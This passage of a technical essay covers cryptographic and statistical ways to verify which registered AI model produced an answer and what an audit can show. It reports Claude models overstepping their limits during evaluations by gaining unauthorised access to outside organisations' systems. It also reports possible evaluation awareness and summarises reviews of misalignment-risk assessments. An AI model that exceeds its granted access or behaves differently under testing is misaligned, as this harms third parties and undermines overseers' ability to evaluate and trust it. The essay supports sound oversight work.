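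The provider must not be able to tell in advance which answers the hospital will check. It also has to keep whatever the proof requires, such as the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose words. A missing proof has to count as a failed one, since otherwise the provider would decline to prove the answers it faked. If only some customers ask for proofs, the provider can use any model to answer the others.

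*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) includes a challenge that checks whether an answer matches the weights whose performance was attested. Its largest demonstrations used small transformers.

### From a language model to a provable calculation

A proof of inference must show that y = F(W, x), where x is the prompt, y the answer and W the weights behind a public commitment. The first obstacle is that F can give different answers for the same W and x. Language models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics chips change the order depending on factors such as how many requests they are processing together.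 A tiny difference can change one token, which may then change all the text after it.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an exact integer version. The weights become whole numbers from −127 to 127, the rules specify every rounding step, and values of functions such as exponentials come from published tables. Commercial provers face the same constraint. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable lists integer rounding of matrix products among its system's temporary limitations.

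The proof then works modulo a prime, which in Sable is about 2.1 billion. A sum that exceeds the prime wraps round to a smaller number, and a cheating prover could use this to pass off a wrong calculation as correct. Solberg prevents this by proving a bound for every step. The sums in ordinary layers, for example, stay below 2^29, about a quarter of the prime.

An encoded copy of the weights goes into a hash tree like the Merkle tree described earlier. The proof starts from the answer and works back through every layer to the prompt. Matrix multiplications account for most of the computation, and Sable checks them with a technique called sumcheck.

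A layer with two inputs and two outputs can illustrate one step. If its weights are 2 and 3 in the first row and 1 and 4 in the second, and its inputs are 5 and 6, then its outputs are 2 · 5 + 3 · 6 = 28 and 1 · 5 + 4 · 6 = 29. The verifier wants to check these outputs without redoing the multiplication.

1. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and blends the two outputs into one value, (1 − 3) · 28 + 3 · 29 = 31. The same blend turns the two rows of weights into one row, −1 and 6. If the outputs are right, −1 · 5 + 6 · 6 must also be 31.
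2. The prover writes the blended weights as the line −1 + 7t, which equals −1 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, and the inputs as the line 5 + t. It sends the product of the two lines, G(t) = −5 + 34t + 7t². The verifier checks that G(0) + G(1) = −5 + 36 = 31.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, and computes G(2) = 91. The prover now has to show that the two lines really have the values 13 and 7 at that point, since 13 · 7 = 91.

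The prover gets the 13 by opening the weight commitment at a single point. The 7 becomes a claim about the outputs of the layer below, and the verifier repeats the procedure on each layer until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. If the prover had claimed outputs of 28 and 30, the blend would have been 34 and the prover would have needed a different G. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false G almost certainly fails when the random numbers come from a large range.

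For a real layer with thousands of inputs, the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 about a dozen times, because each round halves what remains. A hash supplies the random numbers, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. A zero-knowledge version must also mask values such as 13, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve is a zero-knowledge SNARK (zkSNARK), so the proof hides the weights. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the uses Anthropic lists include letting regulators enforce that providers serve only approved models.

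Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network, here about 17 billion parameters. The prover's work depends on the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

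- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A single Nvidia H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that the only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. It reaches its top speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes, so a doctor would see the answer long before the proof was ready.

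If the hospital receives 10,000 answers a day and each fits in one window, proving all of them would take about 26 hours on one H100. The proofs would total 188 GB, and checking them would take the hospital 58 hours on one processor core. For a random 1% of the answers, proving would take about 15 minutes on one H100 and checking 35 minutes on one core. Sampling is affordable at this scale, and proving every answer may be too for a medical service that charges enough.

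The prototype has a more serious limitation than its speed. By default, Solberg explains, a proof checks only that the one token following the window is the model's top choice, and takes the tokens in the window as given. For a 300-token answer, a proof about the final token would leave 299 unchecked. The provider could let a cheaper model write the whole answer and would pass whenever the approved model would have chosen the same final token, such as a full stop. The hospital could instead demand proofs at random positions, or use an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion than top choice.

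Neither policy checks sampling, the controlled randomness most services use to choose words. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. If the full answer were "Safe to combine, except in patients with kidney disease", a provider could cut it to "Safe to combine" and still pass the check.

The integer version of Maverick picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In a 300-token answer, that is 20 to 28 tokens. A provider that serves the 16-bit model therefore cannot expect its answers to pass a strict proof. It has to serve the integer version, and the registrar has to test and register that version.

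The FlashProve team stated and proved the protocol's security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean code and the running code contain separate versions of the protocol, and that Anthropic does not promise they match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

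### Whole replies, and ordinary arithmetic

Sable, also published in November 2026, covers the parts of a reply that FlashProve does not. One proof shows that every token followed the committed model's sampling rule and that the reply stopped where it should. To prevent the provider from choosing convenient random numbers, Sable derives the seed by hashing a nonce from the client together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. The provider could still refuse to answer until it receives a nonce that gives a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

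On one Nvidia workstation card, Sable proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. This is 41 to 50 times as long as serving the same tokens with Solberg's integer software takes. The integer version of that model is somewhat worse than the original, with 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions came within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

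The main drawback for a registry is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals four numbers at each of 153 random spots in every column of the encoded weights. A column of 2^23 weights becomes 2^24 encoded numbers, and any half of them determines the rest. After collecting about 19,000 proofs, a client will have seen half and can calculate every weight. The hospital with 10,000 answers a day would reach that point before the end of the second day. Solberg recommends the current system for open-weight models and plans to add a zero-knowledge layer.

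FlashProve-Next, a separate project by Song, an independent researcher, leaves the provider's serving software unchanged. The provider publishes a hiding commitment to the deployed weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rounding error allowed for each type of operation. While the model answers in ordinary floating point, the software records intermediate values. The provider then commits to the record, and a hash determines which randomly chosen pieces of the computation must be proved, with computationally heavier pieces more likely to be chosen. Each proof starts from the recorded inputs to its piece and checks that the result is within the permitted error, so rounding differences cannot build up from layer to layer.

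This weakens the guarantee. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in any category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. If at least half of a category is wrong, 105 random samples all look right with probability at most 2^(−105), which is low enough to defeat a provider that makes 2^64 attempts. FlashProve-Next takes this many samples from each of three categories, 315 in all. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples in all, about 6.6 times as many.

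Song argues that this is enough against the ways providers are likely to save money. For example, sending a question to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece of the computation wrong. It is not enough against someone who changes a single "not" in a drug warning, and Song explicitly excludes such tampering. Song also excludes a more contrived trick in which the provider erases the earlier text's internal values above a low layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing that text, but nobody has measured how it affects the answers.

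The faster version of FlashProve-Next's prover lacks a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge, and the paper leaves hiding differences between model architectures for later. That prover took 450 seconds of GPU time for a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Song reached 4 billion parameters only with a development setting, and a live test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved just one part of the statement and used public weights.

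### Cheaper evidence

Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by replacing the exact proof with random checks. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation in a hash tree. The client picks a random output value, and the provider reveals it along with the values and weights that feed into it. In the two-by-two layer above, the client would see the inputs 5 and 6 and the weights 2 and 3, and check that 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28. A real network also applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The client then picks one of the inputs at random and checks it in the same way, repeating this until the checks reach the prompt.

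Checking isolated values works less well than following a path from output to input. In the experiments, when a different model had produced an answer, its intermediate values often revealed the substitution only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass. A path from output to input always includes the late layers.

The method's security relies on the observation that two models that behave very differently also compute different intermediate values, so a record from the wrong model should fail along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and the forgeries they tried, such as adjusting the record by gradient descent, failed. But the guarantee covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the intended model. A provider that rounds an approved model's weights slightly more coarsely may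 go unnoticed, even though the digest has changed.

The checks also reveal weights and intermediate values. Even a few exact weights from an open-weight model would let the hospital find the matching download, so this method cannot keep the registry entry hidden unless it is made zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to do this. They also give a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of them honest, in which the client narrows a disagreement to a single step in a logarithmic number of rounds. Using that protocol with a secret model would mean giving the weights to a second company.

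Remote attestation relies on trusted hardware instead of a proof of the computation. A processor with a protected mode hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. The hospital compares the hash with that of a program it has inspected. If they match, the hospital knows which program is running, provided the chip works as advertised.

For a registry, the program could work as follows (these steps are derived here from the general mechanism). When it starts, it hashes the weights file to get a digest m, takes the deployer's secret random number s, and checks that D = g^m · h^s. It then creates a signing key inside the protected memory, has the chip attest to that key together with D, and uses the key to sign every answer. The hospital checks the attestation and the OR proof once, then checks one ordinary signature per answer. The same program has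 to work for all forty models, because a different program for each would reveal which one is deployed.

This covers every answer at close to the normal cost of serving, without requiring integer arithmetic or limiting length. According to Song, it instead requires trust in the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use. The provider also has physical possession of the machine. The method works only on chips with the feature, which according to Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

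| Evidence | What the hospital has to trust | Are the weights safe? | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | hash functions, and that the code matches the verified protocol | yes | 70 to 95 times serving |
| Sable | hash functions, and the published commitment to the weights | only for about 19,000 proofs | 41 to 50 times serving |
| FlashProve-Next | hash functions, and the published error limits | intended, with the proof incomplete | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
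| Sampled trace checks | that different models leave different traces | no | milliseconds |
| Remote attestation | the chip maker and the chip's physical security | yes, if the chip holds | close to normal serving |

If the hospital in the example is willing to trust a chip maker, remote attestation is probably its best choice today. Proofs of inference are better for disputes, because anyone can check them years later without relying on a particular company's keys.

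### Joining the proof of inference to the registry

Connecting a proof of inference to the registry takes more work because FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next all commit to the weights with hash trees, while the OR proof uses Pedersen commitments. The hospital would receive a tree root K with the answers and a deployment commitment D with the membership proof, and it would have to know that both refer to the same model.

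If the deployer is willing to name its entry, the registrar can publish the root beside it. This doesn't work for a hidden entry, because a plain root is always the same for the same weights. Anyone can recompute a Sable root from an open-weight model and see whether it matches. With a closed model, customers could compare roots to find out whether they are using the same model. The deployer therefore needs a fresh tree commitment that includes randomness, as FlashProve's does, and a proof that K and D hold the same weights. The construction below is derived from standard parts and is not a published scheme.

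The direct way is to prove that the weights inside K hash to the digest inside D. If the registry uses SHA-256 digests, this takes an estimated tens of trillions of constraints for a 100-gigabyte file, as discussed earlier. Using the hash function BLAKE3 instead is more realistic. Solberg built a BLAKE3 circuit that takes 2.8 microseconds of proving time for each 64-byte block, so 100 gigabytes would take about 75 minutes. That figure excludes the time needed to commit to the circuit's working values, and the circuit would need a zero-knowledge version. But the deployer has to do this only once for each K, so even several hours might be acceptable.

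A faster way is to compare the two sets of weights at one random point, as the sumcheck does. At approval, the registrar builds a plain hash tree over the integer weights of model i. It hashes the root Rᵢ to a number mᵢ and puts this number into the registry commitment Cᵢ in place of the SHA-256 digest of the file. The deployer of that model then proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a fresh tree commitment K to the weights and a fresh D = g^m · h^s, where m is the hash of the plain root R.
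2. It hashes K, D, the registry and the hospital's nonce to get a random point z.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows R, s and a value v such that D contains the hash of R, the tree under R has the value v at z, and K also has the value v at z.

The root R and the value v stay hidden. In the toy layer, the four weights 2, 3, 1 and 4 had the value 13 at the point (3, 2). If the deployer had changed the last weight to 5, the value would have been 19 and the comparison would have failed. For 400 billion weights, the point has 39 coordinates. If each coordinate is chosen at random from about 2^124 numbers, as Sable's challenges are, two different sets of weights have the same value at that point with probability at most 39/2^124.

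The steps must happen in this order because a deployer that knew the point in advance could choose other weights that give the same value there. For example, the weights 4, 4, 1 and 4 also have the value 13 at (3, 2), although two of them are wrong. For the same reason, the registrar cannot use the value at a fixed, published point as a short digest of the weights.

To prove step 3, the deployer has to show that it checked paths in the plain hash tree, without revealing the paths. Solberg counts 4.2 million BLAKE3 blocks in verifying an entire Sable proof, which would take about 12 seconds at 2.8 microseconds per block. Opening the tree at one point is only part of that verification, and the two exponentiations in D add comparatively little. So this join would probably take seconds or minutes, once somebody has written and checked the code.

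The hospital then has three linked proofs. The OR proof shows that D matches an approved entry, the join shows that K contains the weights registered under that entry, and each proof of inference shows that the weights in K produced an answer. The deployer needs to produce the first two only when it changes K or D, or when the registry changes. Giving each customer its own K would prevent comparisons between customers but would take 39 minutes of work per customer at FlashProve's speed, or 650 hours for a thousand customers.

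The digest should also cover the fixed numbers the proof system uses besides the weights, such as scaling factors and the tables for exponentials. Solberg warns that the client must never take these from the server. A provider that supplied its own tables could make the approved weights compute something else.

The join is also only as secure as the weaker of the two commitments. FlashProve's hash-based proofs should withstand a quantum computer, but a deployer with one could open the commitment D to any digest and attach an unapproved model.

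If the registrar is allowed to know which model each deployer runs, the join proof is unnecessary. The deployer privately opens K and D to the registrar, which signs a statement that they match. This keeps the entry hidden from the hospital and requires no new cryptography.

### What the proof can reveal

A proof that hides the weights can still reveal the model's shape. A verifier ordinarily has to know a layer's size to check it, and the number of layers determines the length of the proof. These dimensions can identify a registry entry even among closely related models. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B both have 64 layers and a width of 5,120, but the inner part of each layer is 27,648 wide in Qwen2.5-32B and 25,600 wide in Qwen3-32B. If only three of the forty registered models have the deployed model's dimensions, the OR proof over all forty entries hides the deployed model only among those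 three.

The deployer could pad every model to a common shape, but proving a small model would take as much computation as proving the largest one. Song aims to hide the depth, width and internal layout behind a public profile that gives only upper limits. In the current version, the profiles for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, still reveal the approximate dimensions. Fine-tuned versions of one base model don't have this problem because they have the same dimensions.

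Failed proofs can leak information too. An integer model may differ from the served one on certain prompts, depending on values inside the model. Song shows that if honest proofs fail for such reasons, however rarely, an observer who sends enough prompts can learn from the pattern of failures. A deployer that wants to keep its entry secret therefore needs a system in which honest proofs practically never fail.

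### What remains outside the proof

Sable requires the client to see the complete input, including any system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), and rejects a proof with a hidden prefix. FlashProve-Next commits to the hidden prompt together with the weights. This would let the hospital tell whether the prompt had changed, but not whether the prompt contained an instruction to recommend a particular manufacturer's drugs. To rule that out, the registrar would have to approve the prompt too and include it in the registered digest.

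When a model uses tools, their results become part of its input. A proof can show that the approved model read a certain entry from a drug database and answered accordingly, but not that the entry was correct or came from the database. Song's first version also does not cover text produced by other models, such as summaries of the main model's reasoning, or the separate classifiers that many providers use as filters. If such a filter rewrites an answer after the model has finished, the proof won't match the text on the doctor's screen, but only a client that compares the two will detect the mismatch. If the filter blocks the answer, there is nothing to prove. Each additional model in the chain needs its own commitment and registry entry. A provider that answers routine questions with an unregistered model will still pass the hospital's checks if the hospital requests proofs only for difficult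 questions.

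## What does membership tell anyone about how the model behaves?

Suppose the hospital has a membership proof, a valid proof of inference for the answer on the doctor's screen, and a proof that both refer to the same weights. It then knows that one of the forty approved models produced the answer, but these proofs don't show whether the answer is any good. The membership proof's statement involves an entry number, a digest and two random values, and has no term for accuracy, bias or safety.

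To conclude anything about behaviour, the hospital needs a second premise, which only the registrar can supply:

1. The deployed model has the digest in some registry entry.
2. Every model with a digest in the registry has property P.
3. Therefore the deployed model has property P.

Cryptography supports only the first line. If the registrar is 95% sure that an approved model has the property, the hospital cannot be more than 95% sure based on the proof alone.

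Hiding the entry weakens the conclusion further. Suppose audits put the error rate at no more than 4% for entry 8, 6% for entry 17 and 9% for entry 31. If the provider names entry 8, the hospital can rely on the 4% figure. If the provider hides its entry among the three, the hospital can rely only on 9%, because the model might be the worst of them. Similarly, if the registrar tested 39 of the forty models on questions about children, a proof over all forty does not show a children's hospital that its model was tested. The provider could run the OR proof over only the 39 tested entries, which would make the anonymity set slightly smaller.

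### Why the questions must come after the commitment

The second premise usually rests on a test, but Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass an audit on data its developer already knew and still behave very differently on new data of the same kind.

A milder version of this happens without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, each of which gets 10% of drug questions wrong, and submits the one that does best on 400 published questions. With 400 questions, chance typically moves a measured error rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the submitted one will, by luck, get only about 5% of the published questions wrong, but it will still get 10% of new ones wrong.

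The ordinary statistics of sampling apply only if the model was fixed before anyone drew the questions. Luck and colleagues build this into their definition of a secure audit, which concerns the whole distribution of questions instead of one dataset. The definition has four parts:

- A provider whose model has the property passes, except with a small probability.
- The provider cannot change the model after committing to it.
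- The audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- A provider whose model lacks even a slightly relaxed version of the property fails with high probability.

The last part needs the relaxed version because no finite sample can separate a model just inside a limit from one just outside it.

Their template for meeting the definition is called commit-sample-prove. The provider first commits to the model. The auditor then draws fresh questions, independently of one another, and sends them to the provider, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on them. The template works with any secure commitment scheme and zero-knowledge proof. Because the commitment fixes the model before the auditor draws the questions, a bad model can pass only through an unlucky draw, so the audit is about as reliable as the statistical test it uses.

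The full security proof is harder, because most practical commitments are binding only against provers with limited computing power. The proof works by rewinding the provider and sending it new questions. If the provider then answers with a different model, it has opened one commitment in two ways, which breaks the binding property.

In the hospital's case, the registrar has its own copy of each model and can run the test itself. Luck and colleagues note that an auditor of an openly accessible model can leave out the zero-knowledge part and keep the guarantee. The registrar should still receive the file and the commitment Cᵢ before it draws any questions.

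### How many questions an audit needs

For accuracy, the template uses a permitted error rate t and a margin δ. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error rate on n questions is at most t + δ. A standard bound then limits two kinds of mistake. The probability of rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most t, and the probability of accepting one whose true rate is above t + 2δ, are each at most

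2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose the registrar permits an error rate of 5%, chooses a margin of 2 percentage points and asks 10,000 questions. It accepts a model that gets no more than 700 wrong. The bound is 2e^(−8), or about 0.00067, so a model with a true error rate above 9% would pass at most about once in 1,500 audits. The audit gives no guarantee about models with true error rates between 5% and 9%. Halving the margin to 1 point narrows that range to between 5% and 7%, but requires 40,000 questions.

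Questions also can't be reused after an audit, because the provider has seen them. Forty developers can share one set if they all commit before the registrar reveals it. The chance that at least one bad model passes is then up to forty times as high, or 2.7%, and about 14,100 questions would reduce it to 0.1%. Unlimited resubmission is a bigger problem. With 1,000 attempts, each on fresh questions, a bad model could have up to a 49% chance of passing at least once.

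The bound applies to the average error rate, which can hide a serious weakness. If 1% of the 10,000 questions are about children, getting all of them wrong adds only one point to the model's overall error rate. The auditor could look at those 100 questions separately, but the margin at the same confidence would grow to 20 points, so a pass at the 5% standard would show only that the error rate on questions about children is no more than 45%. To get a two-point margin, the auditor would need 10,000 questions about children.

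Ruling out rare errors also takes a lot of testing. To be 99% confident that a model makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one answer in 10,000, an auditor would have to check about 46,000 answers without finding one.

The guarantee also applies only to the kind of question the auditor samples. An audit based on last year's questions cannot test the model's answers about a drug released this year, and an average over ordinary questions is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a user who searches for the one phrasing that makes it fail.

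Models may also respond differently to inputs that look like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats it as a problem for fixed tests, and describes adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and deployment as further approaches. If a model's weights are fixed, its answers depend only on its input and some random numbers, so in principle it can do better in the audit than in service only if the inputs differ. The registrar should therefore draw its questions from real use where it can, after removing patients' details.

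A model's declared size is not a substitute for testing, because a valid proof of inference does not certify how much computation went into an answer, let alone how capable the model is (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*).

### Identical weights and similar behaviour

The digest shows whether two files are identical, but the registrar audits how a model behaves. The same weights can behave differently in different settings, and models can behave alike without being identical.

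Saving the same weights in another file format changes the digest. So does reordering the neurons in a layer along with the weights applied to their outputs, which leaves the calculation the same. A more common change is re-quantisation, which rounds the weights again so the model can run on cheaper chips. The model's answers may hardly change, but the membership check fails just as it would for a completely different model.

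A small change in a model's weights can make a large difference to its answer, so a registrar that allows for rounding by accepting any weights close to the approved ones could admit a model that behaves differently. In the toy layer from the previous section, the inputs 5 and 6 produced outputs of 28 and 29. If these were the model's scores for the words "stop" and "continue", it would output "continue". Changing one weight from 3 to 3.2 raises the first score to 2 · 5 + 3.2 · 6 = 29.2, and the model outputs "stop" instead. Rounding may turn out to be harmless, but this has to be tested, so the safest course is to test each rounded version and give it its own entry.

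An adapter, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour without changing the digest. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a deployer adds to a model to specialise it. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, a typical design stores two thin matrices, of 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120, and adds their product to the original. The two thin matrices hold 163,840 numbers, or 0.6% of the 26 million in the original. A proof of inference against the base weights would fail. But the base file doesn't change, so the membership proof would still pass, and so would a check by an attested program that hashed only that file.

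The deployer can also change the system prompt, the tools the model can use or the filters around it, and what the model does can depend heavily on these. In a 2026 test of hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic deploys with its generally released models were off. The digest of the weights would have been the same with the safeguards on and the network disconnected.

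Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In all four, which happened during evaluations, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Approval based on a model's behaviour in a sealed test environment may not be valid when the model has internet access.

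The registrar can widen the digest to cover the prompt, the adapter and the list of tools, but then harmless changes will break the match more often. If the system prompt includes today's date, for example, the deployer would need a new entry every day, unless the registrar approved a template with a blank for the date. And no digest made in advance can cover the web pages or patient records that a model will read while answering.

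### What proofs about training can add

A registry entry might include a claim that the developer trained the model only on licensed data, or without patients' records. The membership proof reveals nothing about the training, so it cannot confirm such a claim, and the hospital has to rely on the registrar for that.

In principle, a developer could prove the training run itself. The proof would start from committed data and initial weights and cover every step in which the training algorithm processes a batch of data and adjusts the weights. This is far from practical for language models, judging by the proving times collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Another system took 100 hours to prove that a model with 41,000 parameters was trained with differential privacy,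 a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single record.

Fine-tuning a model on 800 examples, in batches of eight and with three passes through the data, takes 300 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving those steps would take about three days for the small image classifier. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 800 times as large, so if proving time grew in proportion to size, proving the same run would take more than six years. Training a language model from scratch takes far more steps.

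zkLLMPoT avoids this work by leaving the training steps out of the proof, although its name refers to a "proof of training". It proves how the finished model performs, and its steps follow much the same order as the template of Luck and colleagues. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor picks the test text, and the developer proves what the committed model scores on it. The measure can be the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token), the gap in loss between two groups, or a score on prompts that the model should refuse.

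Liang and colleagues report that a proof covering 512 tokens of text takes 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, once per model, and the proofs are 17 to 20 MiB. They measured each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof may take longer. If each question in a 10,000-question audit needed its own 512-token proof, the audit would take about six days for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 15 days for the 13-billion one. A registrar that can run the model itself does not need these proofs. For a developer that will not give the registrar its weights, two weeks on one chip is probably acceptable.

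As with FlashProve, the result would apply only to the integer version of the weights, so the deployer would have to serve that version.

A score can support a claim about the outcome of training. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which an audit could easily detect. The same training raised the loss on the model's original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, which is another reason not to assume that a good result applies to other kinds of question. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a purpose.

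Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) aim at the origin of the data. In their system, *ZKPROV*, an authority such as a hospital hashes a dataset into a tree and signs the root together with a description of the data. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the dataset, subtracts the old weights from the new ones and commits to the differences. It then uses a hash to derive a random-looking multiplier for each difference, from secret values tied to its commitments to the signature and the signed description. For each layer, it adds up the differences times their multipliers. Finally, it proves in zero knowledge that

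- the authority's signature is valid;
- it calculated the multipliers and the sums correctly;
- the differences are the new weights minus the old ones;
- the proof belongs to this particular question and answer.

If a layer's differences are 2 and −1 and the multipliers are 3 and 5, the sum is 2 · 3 − 1 · 5 = 1. None of the four statements involves a step of training, so this calculation would be just as correct if the developer had obtained the differences by training on another dataset. If the developer had not trained the model at all, every difference and every sum would be 0, and the four statements would still be true.

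The system shows that the developer holds a signed description of an approved dataset and has tied it to a particular set of weights, but not that the weights came from training on that dataset. Namazi and colleagues argue that, statistically, only a model that had learned from the claimed data could have ended up with its weights, but their equations do not support this. Their formal definition of soundness counts a proof as forged only if it contains a description that the authority never signed, so a developer that combined a genuine signed description with weights from elsewhere would not count as a forger. The proof is still useful for record-keeping, and it would hold the developer to its claim if other evidence came to light later.

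ZKPROV's proving time is unclear. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 biomedical questions and report a proving time of 1.45 seconds for 32 layers in one table, but about 122 seconds in another. Both times are much shorter than proving the training would take, because ZKPROV proves much less.

Proving that a developer did not use certain data is even harder. Even a complete proof of a fine-tuning run on licensed text would not show that the base model was trained without patients' records. To show that, the proof would have to cover all training from the random initial weights onward, and someone would have to check that the committed data contained no such records.

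### When the approval rests on judgement

An error rate on drug questions is relatively easy to measure. A registrar may also want to know whether a model could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, but the evidence on that is much less certain.

In its August report, Anthropic assesses this risk for its own models. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report considers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low as of July 2026.

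In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

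Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's other reviews also show that a conclusion can be right, or at least plausible, even when the case for it is weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much greater access to internal data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

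A registry would reduce an assessment like this to a yes or a no. Suppose a registrar had read the same evidence in August, agreed that the risk was low and added the model to its list. Every later membership proof would be practically impossible to forge, and a customer could easily conclude that the model's low risk was just as certain. The customer would be relying on a best guess that the reviewers thought the evidence did not firmly support.

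Some of the reasons for the judgement have little to do with the weights. Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models and how it trained the current ones, and partly from its own precautions, such as monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment). Another company that deployed the same weights would pass the membership check even if it took none of those precautions. A judgement based on limited capabilities can also go out of date while the digest stays the same, since better tools may let the model do more.

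### What a fixed identity is good for

Membership can still help people judge behaviour, because evidence about a model is of little use to those who cannot tell whether it concerns the model they are using. Today, if an evaluator finds a fault in a hosted service, the provider can change the model and say that the report is out of date, and customers cannot check.

With a deployment commitment, the evaluator can record that it tested the model behind D. If the provider later switches to a fresh commitment, it can use the single Schnorr proof described earlier to show that the new one holds the same digest, so the old findings still apply. If it refuses, customers know they may need a new evaluation. None of this requires the provider to reveal which model it runs.

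Incident reports benefit in the same way. Anthropic first looked for cases of unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later learned that this search had missed some transcripts with internet access, and found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could trace the incident to a version because it has its own records. A customer of a company that resells a model under its own brand could not trace it, but if the early version's digest were registered, the reseller could prove whether or not it was using that file.

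The released version of Opus 4.6 would presumably have a different digest, and the proof could not show whether that version shares the fault, so somebody would have to test it. An incident report should record the prompt, tools and safeguards along with the commitment, so that testers can reproduce the conditions.

Fixing a model's identity can help even before the model has a public name. In its report, Anthropic refers to one of its models only as "Model 2". If Anthropic had published a commitment to that model's digest with the report, it could later prove that a deployed model was the one it had assessed. Until then, the commitment would have revealed nothing about the weights.

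## How would a registry have to be run for the proof to mean anything?

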